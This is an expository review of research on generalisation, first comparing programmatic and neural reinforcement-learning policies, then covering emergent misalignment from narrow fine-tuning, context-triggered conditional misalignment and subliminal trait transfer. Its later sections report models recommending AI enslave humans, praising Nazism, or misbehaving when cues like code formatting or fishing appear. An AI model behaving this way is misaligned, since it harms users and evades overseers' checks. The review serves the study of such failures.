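The expectation that programs would generalise better goes back at least to *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which argues that the choice of language gives the learner a useful inductive bias. Restricting policies to that language also makes it easier to exclude unwanted ones and to prove properties of the trained policy. Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021), reported that their programs transferred to much larger problems than networks did. Wu, Shen and colleagues, in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policy for Generalization within Task Domain* (2024), used programs with conditional branches to capture subroutines that similar tasks share.

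Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, in *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* (2026), re-examined three of the benchmarks behind these claims. (OOD stands for "out-of-distribution", another term for off-distribution.) The paper grew out of a 2025 workshop paper, which is the source of the figures for the individual tasks. They argue that a parameterisation allows generalisation under two conditions:

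- **Expressivity.** At least one of the policies it can express generalises.
- **Discoverability.** The search algorithm can find such a policy.

The second condition is harder to check, because a policy can get perfect results in training even if the search has not found a behaviour that is easy to express. In a programming language, these behaviours are the ones with short programs, but the search may miss them.

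### A more cautious racing driver

In TORCS, Rajabpour and colleagues first trained networks with the usual reward, which increases with speed along the track and decreases as the car leaves the centre line. All three networks crashed on the test tracks. Programs found by an earlier synthesis method finished those tracks in all three runs.

The researchers then reduced a factor β in the reward from 1 to 0.5. As a simplification, suppose that a car pointing along the track earns a reward equal to its speed times (β − *d*), where *d* is 0 on the centre line and 1 at the edge. With β = 1, going faster increases the reward anywhere on the track. With β = 0.5, it increases the reward only in the middle half of the track and reduces it nearer the edges. Training with β = 0.5 therefore encourages the policy to slow down before bends that might push the car outwards.

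Of 30 networks trained with the lower β on the track G-Track-1, 13 learned to complete it. Of those, 76% also finished G-Track-2 and 69% finished E-Road. On Aalborg, a harder training track, only 4 of 15 networks learned to complete laps, but all 4 finished both of its test tracks.

These successes show that a network can express a policy that generalises, so the earlier networks crashed because training failed to find one. The programs still look more reliable per training run. Only about a third of all 30 networks finished either new track, compared with all three programs, although three runs are very few. The networks that succeeded were also slower on their training tracks.

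Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that the programs generalised because their search had not optimised them as thoroughly as the networks, and that faster programs for the training track would also have crashed on new tracks. They did not test this. If they are right, a parameterisation can help a policy generalise by making the training objective harder to exploit, which is a different advantage from containing better rules.

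### What the policy observes

Karel is a simulated robot that moves around a grid and can pick up or put down markers. Trivedi and colleagues introduced LEAPS, a system that arranges programs in a numerical space so that programs near each other behave similarly, and then searches that space. They trained policies on grids of 8 by 8 or 12 by 12 cells and tested them on grids of 100 by 100.

The language let the programs check only whether the cells in front, to the left and to the right were clear, and whether the robot was standing on a marker. One convolutional network in the comparison received the whole grid. It scored 0.00 to 0.01 on the large grids in four of the five tasks, on a scale where 1.00 means complete success.

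Rajabpour and colleagues gave a small fully connected network the same local information as the programs, together with the robot's last action. The network scored 1.00 on the large grids in those four tasks, across 30 random seeds. They had chosen its training settings by performance on the small grids.

The last action matters because different situations can look the same locally. Suppose the robot climbs a staircase that rises to the right, with open space above it. The following rule works:

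| Front | Left | Right | Last action | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Clear | Blocked | Move | Turn left |
| Clear | Clear | Blocked | Turn left | Move |
| Clear | Clear | Clear | Move | Turn right |
| Clear | Clear | Clear | Turn right | Move |

The last two rows have the same readings but need different actions, so no deterministic policy that depends on the readings alone can climb the stairs this way. If the policy also takes its previous action as input, four rows are enough for a staircase of any length.

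The network's input is four yes-or-no readings and the previous action, which is one of five, so after the first step there are at most 16 × 5 = 80 possible inputs. A 100-by-100 grid therefore produces few inputs, if any, that were missing from training. Such a grid is off-distribution for a policy that receives the whole grid, but the local policy mostly receives a longer sequence of familiar inputs. In mazes, for example, following the right-hand wall works at every size.

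The whole grid contains all the local readings, so a convolutional network could probably express much the same rules. Training did not find them, because many other features of a small grid also predict the right action there. Local observations alone were not enough, however. An LSTM, a network that carries memory from step to step, also received only local information but often failed to learn even the small problems.

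These comparisons do not isolate a single cause. The scores for the convolutional network and the LSTM came from the 2021 experiments, which used five seeds for each. Rajabpour and colleagues also trained on varied starting positions, including every possible placement of the robot and its goal in three tasks. This variety may have helped the small network.

The exception was Harvester, in which the robot has to collect a marker from every cell. The small network scored 0.59 on the small grids and 0.04 on the large ones. A likely reason is that the network isn't expressive enough. To sweep the rows back and forth from bottom to top, the robot has to turn left at the right-hand wall and right at the left-hand wall. In the middle rows, the local readings and the last action can be identical at both walls, so the policy would need more memory to tell them apart. The low score on the small grids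 fits this explanation, though strategies other than this sweep might work.

In Karel, people decided in advance which information the policy could ignore and built that decision into the language's conditions. A system can instead learn what to remove from its observations, but in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026) point out that the learned filter may fail on unseen observations, and they propose one meant to be more reliable. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops a theory of agents that treat some experiences as equivalent. As its title indicates, having fewer abstract states helps an agent transfer to larger tasks, which agrees with the Karel results.

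### Parking in a narrower space

In the third benchmark, a car has to leave a gap between two parked cars. The gap was 12.0 to 13.5 units long in training and 11.0 to 12.0 in the tests. The solution is repetitive, since the car has to move forwards and backwards several times while steering.

The programmatic policies were state machines, which have several modes, each with its own rule for acting and conditions for switching to other modes. A machine with *n* modes has *n*(*n* − 1) possible switches between modes, so 5 modes allow 20 and 10 modes allow 90. This growth makes large machines hard to find. Rajabpour and colleagues compared the state machines with neural networks trained by Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action. They tested each policy from 100 starting states for each range of gaps.

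| | State machines | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 30 | 15 |
| Average success with training gaps | 26% | 86% |
| Average success with narrower gaps | 16% | 18% |
| Runs that solved all 100 training cases | 2 | 6 |
| Runs that solved all 100 test cases | 2 | 0 |

Which policies did better depends on the measure. The networks had a slightly higher success rate in the tests, but their rate fell by 68 percentage points from training to testing, while that of the state machines fell by only 10. The smaller drop is weak evidence that the state machines generalise better, because they usually failed in training too.

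The two perfect state machines are more interesting because they solved every case in both settings. But even if networks succeeded just as often, in one run out of 15, there would be a 36% chance that 15 runs produced no perfect network. None of the six networks that were perfect in training remained perfect in the tests, which is stronger evidence, although these numbers are small too.

The perfect state machines satisfy the expressivity condition, but the search rarely found one. Rajabpour and colleagues argue that a recurrent network could represent the same solution, as could even a decision tree if its input included the last action, but they found no neural policy that generalised reliably here. Their 2026 paper concludes that, with suitable changes to training, networks can match or exceed programs on the three benchmarks. For Parking, the workshop results support this conclusion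 only for the average success rate.

### A maze that calls for memory

Rajabpour and colleagues also looked for a task where programs should have a real advantage. SparseMaze has corridors two cells wide, so the robot does not always have an adjacent wall to follow. To find a shortest path with only local observations, it has to remember which cells it has visited. They trained on 20-by-20 mazes and tested on 100-by-100 ones.

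The programmatic policy came from FunSearch, a method in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and a score determines which versions to keep. After 21 rounds, FunSearch produced breadth-first search, which uses a queue to explore cells in order of their distance from the start, so the first path it finds to the goal is a shortest one. This program scored 1.00 on both small and large mazes. A recurrent neural network scored 0.09 on the small mazes and 0.11 on the large ones.

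This is weak evidence that programs generalise better. The program could read the positions of the robot, the goal and every wall, so it planned the whole route before the robot moved. The network had a harder problem, because it received only local observations and was rewarded only at the goal. Breadth-first search had also probably appeared many times in the language model's training data, while the network started from random weights. The program's score came from a single run of FunSearch.

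The network's average score was no lower on the large mazes than on the small ones, so the experiment found that the network failed to learn and did not really test generalisation. The experiment also can't show why the network failed. The network may have been unable to remember which cells it had visited, or it may have reached the goal too rarely to learn from the reward. A fairer test would give both policies the same observations.

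Other work does suggest that long paths are difficult for neural networks. *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (Tong et al., 2026) found that language models trained to find shortest paths performed well on unseen maps but consistently failed on longer problems. Reinforcement learning made training more stable but did not remove this limit.

### The same conditions in planning problems

*Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) reached similar conclusions without comparing networks with programs. It tested graph neural networks, which process objects and the relations between them, on ten families of planning problems. In six of them, standard reinforcement learning produced policies that worked almost perfectly on the whole family.

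Three families failed for structural reasons. In some cases the network could not express the necessary distinctions. It helped to add derived facts to the state, such as that one block is somewhere above another, which changes what the policy observes. In other cases the best solution to each training problem conflicted with a general rule. For example, taking all the blocks off a pile and rebuilding it works for any number of blocks, but is often not the quickest method. The researchers dealt with this conflict by changing the objective that training minimised, much as the lower β in TORCS favoured slower driving.

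A proof can sometimes establish the first condition for programs. *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that optimal programs exist for navigation in gridworlds and gives upper limits on their length. These limits narrow the search but do not guarantee that a learner will find an optimal program.

### A decision tree with a visible mistake

A decision tree is a simple kind of programmatic policy. It applies a series of tests, each comparing one feature with a threshold, until it reaches an action. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, trained trees directly by policy gradient. The method uses the tree's hard tests to choose actions but treats them as smooth when computing gradients.

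Other methods first train a neural network and then fit a tree to its actions, or train a "soft" tree with gradual tests and then sharpen the tests. Either conversion can change the policy, so someone who reads the converted tree may not be reading the policy that training produced. In a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, the directly trained trees and ordinary networks both averaged 500 points, while trees of depth 5 fitted to a network averaged 446 and sharpened soft trees averaged 128.

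*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) introduced the direct method, SYMPOL, and gave an example of a tree that misgeneralised. In a gridworld called DistShift, the agent had to reach a goal square and avoid lava. The tree solved the training task consistently, but the researchers could see from the tests at its nodes that it had not captured the real task. When they moved the goal or the lava, the agent got stuck. They then retrained the tree with the goal and lava in random positions.

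Such a mistake can be visible in a decision tree. For example, the rule "go forward if the next square is free, otherwise turn right" might always reach a goal in a fixed corner. No test in the tree refers to the goal, so a reader can predict that moving it will cause problems. The fact that the rule is short and easy to read does not prevent training from choosing it. Finding the same mistake in a neural network would usually require tests in altered environments or a detailed analysis of the network's internal activity.

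The researchers describe the DistShift case as goal misgeneralisation, but an agent that gets stuck may simply have become incompetent. The tree shows which features determine each action, but people still have to judge whether the behaviour amounts to pursuing a goal.

Inspection becomes harder as programs grow. Marton's trees had about 50 nodes on average, whereas VIPER, a method that fits trees to networks, produces trees with about 1,000. *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* (2026) describes a still larger policy, a C program that a language model developed for the survival game Craftax. Its code mixed general skills with a strategy for reaching the game's eighth floor. The researchers separated the two into a fixed part, which handles navigation, memory and crafting, and an editable list of rules in order of priority. At each step, the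 first rule that applies determines the action. If the separation is clean, changing the rules gives the agent a new objective without affecting its skills, and a reader can look for a wrong goal mainly in the rules.

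## Language models fine-tuned on narrow harmful tasks

Most of the policies in the earlier sections learned their task from scratch. Fine-tuning continues training a model that has already learned from a large body of text, usually on a small dataset for one task. The dataset doesn't specify how the model should answer questions outside that task, and how those answers change depends partly on what the model learned before fine-tuning.

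### Features that are easy to extract

In an early test of this idea in 2023, Cruz and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train GPT-2 to continue film reviews. They rewarded positive text if the prompt had a target feature and negative text if it didn't. In one task, the target feature was a high rating at the start of the prompt, such as "9/10", and the spurious feature was the word "review" after the rating. Every training prompt had both features or neither, so a policy could earn the full reward by relying on either one. Test prompts with only one feature showed which one the model used.

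Before this training began, the researchers measured each feature's description length, which is shorter when the feature is easier to extract. Policies scored higher on the test prompts when the target feature had a shorter description than the spurious one. The researchers also added training prompts that had only the spurious feature, as evidence against relying on it. The last column shows what share of the training prompts had to be of this kind for policies to do well when the spurious feature appeared alone.

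| Target feature | Spurious feature | Bits for spurious ÷ bits for target | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces | Hyphen at the start | 0.19 | 50% |
| High rating | The word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | "A" at the start | 0.65 | 1% |
| Hyphen at the start | Even number of spaces | 5.64 | None |

Policies that learned to ignore the spurious feature did not always learn the target one. In most tasks with a hard target feature, they still did badly on prompts that had only that feature. When half the prompts in the first task were counterexamples, rewards also fell on prompts with both features, possibly because the policy had learned to write negative text every time. The experiments used small models and one pair of features at a time.

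### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In larger models, fine-tuning can change behaviour far more broadly. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests. Each answer was code with a security vulnerability and no comment. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on held-out requests.

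The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight open questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second language model scored how harmful each answer was, and a similar check removed incoherent answers. About 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. Some recommended that AI enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1. Betley's group calls this effect emergent misalignment.

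Models trained on secure code did not show emergent misalignment, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example for a lesson. The researchers therefore suspect that the assistant's apparent intent matters more than the code itself. They distinguish emergent misalignment from goal misgeneralisation because the harmful answers are diffuse and don't seem to serve any one goal.

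Insecure code is an awkward dataset for studying the effect in smaller models. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that a 32-billion-weight Qwen coding model fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time and incoherent answers 33% of the time. Ordinary Qwen models of the same size, fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or tips for extreme sports, gave misaligned answers 18% to 39% of the time and incoherent answers less than 1% of the time.

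### Forcing a narrow solution

A model that gives bad medical advice but otherwise behaves as before would also fit the medical training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) investigates why fine-tuning instead produces a broad change in behaviour, which experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict.

In an early version of the experiments, the researchers fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. They first tried to confine the misalignment to medical questions by adding good advice on other topics. The model still became broadly misaligned when one sixth of the data was bad advice. With 12 good examples for every bad one, the general misalignment disappeared, but the rate of bad medical advice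 also fell, to less than 5%.

They then penalised changes on other topics directly. Training minimised

loss on bad medical advice + β × (KL divergence from the original model on other topics)

The KL divergence measures how much the fine-tuned model's next-token probabilities differ from the original model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers calculated the divergence on medical examples rewritten as questions about other subjects, such as finance, with both good and bad answers. With a strong penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. The model can therefore learn the narrow policy, but ordinary training doesn't produce it.

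With a weaker penalty, some models gave no misaligned answers to the general questions but became broadly misaligned when the researchers multiplied the learned weights by a constant. These models had learned the general change too weakly for it to show in their answers. The researchers compared only narrow models that stayed narrow when their learned weights were scaled in this way.

### Efficiency and stability

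The comparison covered three ways to parameterise the change. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to the model's internal activity at one layer. A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, leaves the original weight matrix *W*₀ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

*W* = *W*₀ + *AB*

The researchers trained a steering vector, a rank-1 adapter and a rank-32 adapter, each in a general and a narrow version, at layer 24 of a 48-layer model. For a 5,120 by 5,120 weight matrix, a rank-1 adapter has 10,240 trainable parameters and a rank-32 adapter has 327,680, compared with about 26 million in the whole matrix.

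They call a solution efficient if it achieves a low loss with a small norm. To measure this, they scaled each learned change up and down and recorded the loss on the medical training data at each size. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger norm to reach their lowest loss, and even then their loss was higher than that of the general solution with the same parameterisation.

Stability means that the loss rises little when the weights are disturbed. If *x* is the learned change and *y* is random noise perpendicular to it, the disturbed version is

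*x*′ = √(1 − ε²) *x* + ε*y*

where ε sets the amount of noise. The narrow solution's loss rose faster in all three parameterisations. The researchers also removed the KL penalty from narrow models and continued training on the medical data. Both the steering vector and the adapters returned to the general solution.

Another measure is how much each change alters the model's predictions on pretraining text, the ordinary text a model first learns to predict. When the two changes had the same norm, the general one altered these predictions more than the narrow one did. In slides from 2025, Soligo and colleagues described this measure as still poorly defined, and said that none of their measures had a strong theoretical grounding or had been validated for predicting how a new model would generalise.

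### A model with two directions

A small example shows how efficiency could produce the broad change. Suppose fine-tuning can move the weights by *g* in a general direction and by *n* in a narrow one. Each unit of *g* makes medical advice worse by 0.5, and each unit of *n* makes it worse by 0.2. The general direction has the same effect on every topic, while the narrow one affects only medicine. The training data require a total effect of 1 on medical advice:

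0.5*g* + 0.2*n* = 1

Gradient descent from zero changes *g* and *n* in the ratio 0.5 : 0.2, so it reaches the fit with the smallest L2 norm, as it did for the braking policy. That fit has *g* = 0.5/0.29 ≈ 1.72 and *n* = 0.2/0.29 ≈ 0.69. The general direction therefore produces 0.5 × 1.72 ≈ 86% of the effect.

| Solution | *g* | *n* | Norm | Effect on medical advice | Effect on other topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
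| Smallest norm | 1.72 | 0.69 | 1.86 | 1 | 0.86 |
| General direction only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Narrow direction only | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Fine-tuning on the medical data affects other topics because the general direction, *g*, fits those data with a smaller L2 norm, even though the data don't require any effect outside medicine. A strong penalty on changes outside medicine counts heavily against *g* and moves the solution towards the one in the last row.

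The example also suggests that stability is not evidence independent of efficiency. Let ε be 0.1, and let the noise be as long as the learned change. The general-only solution is (2, 0), so perpendicular noise can change its effect by up to 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04 either way. The narrow-only solution is (0, 5), so the change can reach 5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.25. The largest squared error is about 0.002 for the general solution and 0.065 for the narrow one. The narrow solution is less stable here because it is less efficient. It needs a larger norm, and the noise perpendicular to it lies along the general direction, which has more effect per unit of length.

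But the example cannot explain why narrow models return to the general solution when the penalty is removed. All three rows fit the data perfectly, so without the penalty the gradient would be zero. The real narrow models had a higher training loss than the general ones, so moving towards the general solution could lower their loss. It is less obvious why a generally harmful policy should predict bad medical advice better than a policy specialised in it.

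The narrow policy may have a higher training loss than the general one because it has to recognise medical questions and sometimes fails. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, so rare failures can raise the average considerably. Suppose the general policy always gives the harmful token a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. The narrow policy gives it 0.6 in 95% of cases but only 0.005 when it fails to recognise the topic. Its average loss is 0.95 × 0.51 + 0.05 × 5.30 ≈ 0.75, which is worse. However, language models are very good at recognising medical questions, and a narrow policy could treat doubtful cases as medical. Another possibility is that a harmful persona is quicker to learn than a conditional rule, so the narrow policy stays imprecise for longer during training.

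### Searching for a narrow solution without a penalty

If the general solution is easier to learn, changing only the training schedule should rarely lead to the narrow one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice using several learning-rate schedules. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both lower training loss and better alignment than the other, since this could indicate that the two runs had reached different kinds of solution.

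With 24 test questions, the largest gap in alignment between such runs was about 17 points out of 100. With 200 or more questions, it was at most about 4 points, so the larger gap was probably noise. In most of the experiments on several datasets, models that fitted the harmful data better were also more misaligned elsewhere. Both findings are consistent with the efficiency account. But changing the schedule is a mild intervention, and the runs may all have ended in the same region of weight space.

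For one dataset, Zhang and colleagues collected chemistry questions from a public question-and-answer site and trained models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the upvoted ones caused some. If the upvoted answers were good advice, bad advice cannot be the whole cause. Fine-tuning may also weaken the model's earlier safety training, whatever the new data contain.

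Betley's group has evidence that this erosion is not the whole cause either. They fine-tuned a base model, which had been pretrained but not trained as an assistant, on insecure code, and it also became misaligned. It answered every question with code, so they placed the test questions inside a programming task. In that format, some answers were both insecure code and a harmful statement, which makes the rate of misalignment uncertain. A base model trained on secure code gave far fewer misaligned answers in the same test.

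### Spread across topics and tasks

In the example with two directions, the general direction affects all other topics equally. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, tested how evenly harmful behaviour spreads in practice. They combined each of three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with each of four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticising and summarising). They then fine-tuned a model on harmful answers from one of the 12 combinations and tested it on all 12.

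Misalignment spread easily between topics but less easily between tasks. A model trained to tutor badly in medicine was likely to tutor badly in finance too, but less likely to write harmful summaries. Misalignment spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both tell the user what to do. The wording of a prompt also mattered, since an open question about a risky investment leaves more room for a harmful answer than a request to summarise a passage of mathematics.

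These results complicate the contrast between a general and a narrow solution. Being harmful only in medicine looks narrow to a person, but the model may organise its behaviour more by task than by topic. A policy that is harmful whenever it gives advice is narrower than one that is harmful everywhere, and it might need a smaller change to the parameters than one that is harmful only about medicine. Soligo's group compared only the narrowest and broadest of these three policies.

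### Misalignment that depends on the context

Mixing harmful data with good data failed to produce a useful narrow model in the medical experiments, but in other settings it produces a model that looks aligned. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time.

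Adding an instruction to format the answer as a Python string made the prompt resemble the coding data, and 22.3% of the answers were then misaligned, even though only 20% of the training data was insecure code. GPT-4.1 reached 31.2% under the same conditions. Models trained on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of harmless chat were also misaligned when the prompt contained cues related to code.

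In another experiment, the training data consisted of recipes, and only the fish recipes contained poison. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% were misaligned when the user wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry.

A policy can therefore misbehave only in certain contexts but in many different ways within them. The harmless data act somewhat like the KL penalty, because they penalise misalignment in ordinary conversation. They don't penalise it in contexts that resemble the harmful data, so the easily learned general change can persist there. This weakens the claim that models have difficulty learning a condition. GPT-4o learned to link misalignment to fish from between a few hundred and two thousand poisonous recipes, depending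 on the mixture. The difficulty seems to lie in limiting the harm to the behaviour in the training data.

The narrow medical models' score of 0% on the eight general questions does not rule out broad misalignment in a medical setting, because those questions contain no medical cues. For example, a model might answer honestly about running a country but dishonestly about running a hospital.

Dubiński and colleagues also re-examined one of the original controls. Models trained on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes had seemed safe. But GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on those data gave misaligned answers at a significant rate when told that the test questions were for educational purposes. The user's stated reason may limit where the misalignment appears without preventing the model from learning it.

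### How broad the effect really is

Some researchers argue that the usual tests exaggerate how far misalignment spreads. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes Qwen models with 4 billion weights, fine-tuned on ordinary datasets such as customer support and fiction. The standard judge marked many of their answers as misaligned. In some of those answers, the fiction model had simply replied to a serious question with a story, or a small model had got a fact about electricity wrong.

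The post proposes counting only answers that show a generally harmful character, which excludes harmful answers on the training topic and answers that bring up that topic in reply to an open-ended question. Giving the judge these distinctions and a description of the training data lowered the measured rates, leaving only traces of emergent misalignment for the finance and fiction datasets. This drop does not undermine the results for GPT-4o, since the post studied small models trained on harmless data. Jan Betley replied that he had checked the original judge by hand for GPT-4o and had told it to set aside irrelevant code. He agreed that the problem is serious when researchers compare the strength of the effect across models.

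*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) addresses most of these objections with a larger test. The researchers fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and tested them with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They excluded test items on the subject of the training data and measured loss of ability separately. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment, so neither the test prompts nor fine-tuning itself can explain the effect in these models. The contrast with the upvoted chemistry answers suggests that erosion depends on the kind of data, though the two studies also used different tests.

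Models with nearly the same overall rate could differ greatly in which behaviours had changed. This seems to conflict with Soligo and colleagues' finding that different harmful datasets lead to the same internal direction. However, their slides report a cosine similarity above 0.8 between these directions, where 1 means identical. At a cosine of 0.8, the component of one vector perpendicular to the other is still 0.6 of its length, which leaves plenty of room for behaviour to differ. Chance may also explain some of the variation, because Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset.

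Surface features of the data can also distort conclusions about how lasting the misalignment is. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to undo it almost immediately, but the researchers traced most of this effect to differences in answer length. After they matched the lengths, models could become misaligned and realigned repeatedly.

### The adapter and the pretrained weights

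*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports the broad result in every model family, size and fine-tuning method tested, including training all the weights. The effect therefore does not require the restriction that a low-rank adapter places on weight changes. Low rank also does not rule out the narrow solution, since even a steering vector could learn it with the KL penalty. A steering vector adds the same numbers whatever the topic, so the later layers must have turned that constant addition into different behaviour on medical questions.

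The adapter can still affect how much training uses the general direction. In the example with two directions, a parameterisation that favours a small L1 norm would lead to *g* = 2 and *n* = 0, which raises the general share from 86% to 100%. Rescaling the parameters could favour the narrow direction instead, just as doubling the temperature reading changed the heating controller. But the general solution was more efficient in all three parameterisations that Soligo's group compared, so the result is less likely to be an accident of one of them. All three acted at the same layer, however, so the comparison provides little evidence about adapters placed elsewhere.

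The adapter's rank mattered when the researchers trained repeatedly on very few examples. The model could stay narrowly misaligned without a penalty when trained on about 4 different examples with a rank-1 adapter, or 15 to 25 with a rank-32 adapter. These models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some answered in Mandarin. With so little data, memorising the examples may be easier than changing the model's general behaviour, and an adapter with more weights can memorise more examples.

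Several results suggest that the pretrained weights have the larger influence. *Model Organisms* reports that fine-tuning on insecure code misaligned the 32-billion-weight Qwen coding model but not the ordinary Qwen model of the same size. Zhang and colleagues used a model's internal activity on each test question before fine-tuning to explain 20% to 50% of the variation across questions in how harmless its answers were after fine-tuning. The rest of the variation must come from other factors, including the fine-tuning data.

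The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Askin and colleagues controlled the pretraining data. They pretrained a small transformer on artificial sequences. Each task had two valid kinds of answer, one of which they labelled "misaligned". They then trained the model to give the aligned answer everywhere, before fine-tuning it on misaligned answers for one task in one domain.

For the hardest task, raising the share of misaligned answers in pretraining from 32.5% to 100% increased the spread of misalignment to other domains from about 7% to 15%. Relative to the misalignment in the domain used for fine-tuning, the spread rose from 20% to 37%. For the easiest task, it stayed between 15% and 18%. In a related experiment, misalignment also spread further for tasks that the model had already learned well when fine-tuning began, perhaps because the model used the same internal computation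 for them in every domain.

Only the pretraining data differed between these models, so the pretrained weights must have caused the change in spread. But the labels were arbitrary and the artificial answers had no harmful meaning, so the experiment can't show why a real language model would represent insecure code, bad medical advice and praise for dictators as related. To investigate this, researchers could pretrain language models with the same design on different text, fine-tune them with the same adapter on the same bad advice, and measure whether the efficiency of the general solution changes.

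## Language models that pick up traits from unrelated data

A model can also acquire a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) describes experiments in which a language model with some trait, such as a love of owls, acts as a teacher and generates data unrelated to that trait. A student model trained on these data acquires the trait, mostly when both models come from the same base model. The inductive bias here depends on the particular weights from which training starts, as well as on the architecture.

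### Numbers from a teacher that loves cats

Researchers usually use a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of the conversation) to tell the teacher that it loves cats. They ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers, and they discard any answer that contains anything else. They then fine-tune the student on the remaining lists, without the teacher's system prompt, and ask the student for its favourite animal.

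Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, fine-tuned a Qwen model with about 7 billion weights on numbers from a teacher that preferred cats. The student chose the cat in 3.1% of answers before fine-tuning and 91.1% afterwards. A control student, fine-tuned on numbers from a teacher without the preference, chose the cat in 2.9% of answers, so fine-tuning on numbers does not by itself cause the change.

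The effect is less reliable than it appears from these figures. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud's group found that only preferences for the cat, penguin, panda and phoenix transferred in this Qwen model. Like the conditional misalignment in the last section, transfer can also depend on the context. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a student on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. The student named the wolf in 97.9% of answers under the same prompt, 13.0% without a system prompt, and 0.9% under Qwen's usual system prompt.

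Teacher models can also transmit traits through code or written reasoning. Because these traits can include misalignment, Askin and colleagues studied this effect together with emergent misalignment.

### Why imitation moves the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about one small training step. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and training then moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Let *J* be the matrix of output derivatives at the shared weights. Each row contains the derivatives of one output, on one imitation input, with respect to every weight.

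On the imitation inputs, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. If the student minimises half the squared difference, its first gradient step is

student's step = η *J*ᵀ*J*Δ

where η is the step size. The dot product of this step with Δ shows whether the student moves towards the teacher:

Δ · (η *J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = η |*J*Δ|²

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves against Δ, whatever the inputs are. The product is zero only when Δ leaves the outputs on those inputs unchanged.

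If Δ was a small gradient step on some loss, a student's step that points partly along Δ also lowers that loss. This can happen even when the loss is measured on inputs the student is never trained on, such as questions about animals.

For example, if a policy computes *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, its slopes are the features *x*₁ and *x*₂. Suppose the teacher's weights have moved by Δ = (1, 0). If the student imitates the teacher on an input with features (1, 1), then *J*Δ = 1 and the student's step is η(1, 1). Its output on a test input with features (1, 0) then rises by η, although it never trained on that input. If the training features are (0, 1) instead, *J*Δ = 0 and the student does not change, because it already agrees with the teacher on that input.

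The theorem does not guarantee that every output moves in the teacher's direction. If the student imitates the teacher on (1, 1) until their outputs match, its parameters change by (0.5, 0.5). Its output at (1, 0) then rises by 0.5, half as much as the teacher's. But its output at (1, −2) falls by 0.5, even though the teacher's rose by 1.

### The same architecture with other starting weights

In a linear policy, the slope of each output with respect to each weight is the same whatever the weights are, but in a network with several layers it depends on the weights. Suppose a network has one hidden unit with value *h* = *wx*, a trait output *ah* and an extra output *bh*. Training changes only *w*, and the teacher has *a* = *b* = 1. If *x* is 1 and *w* starts at 0, training the teacher's trait output to equal 1 moves *w* to 1, so the extra output also becomes 1.

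| Student | *w* after imitating the extra output | Trait output |
|---|---|---|
| *a* = 1, *b* = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *a* = 1, *b* = −1 | −1 | −1 |

Both students reproduce the extra output perfectly, but only the one with the teacher's starting weights picks up the trait. If the signs of *a* and *b* were random, the two results would be equally common and the average transfer would be zero.

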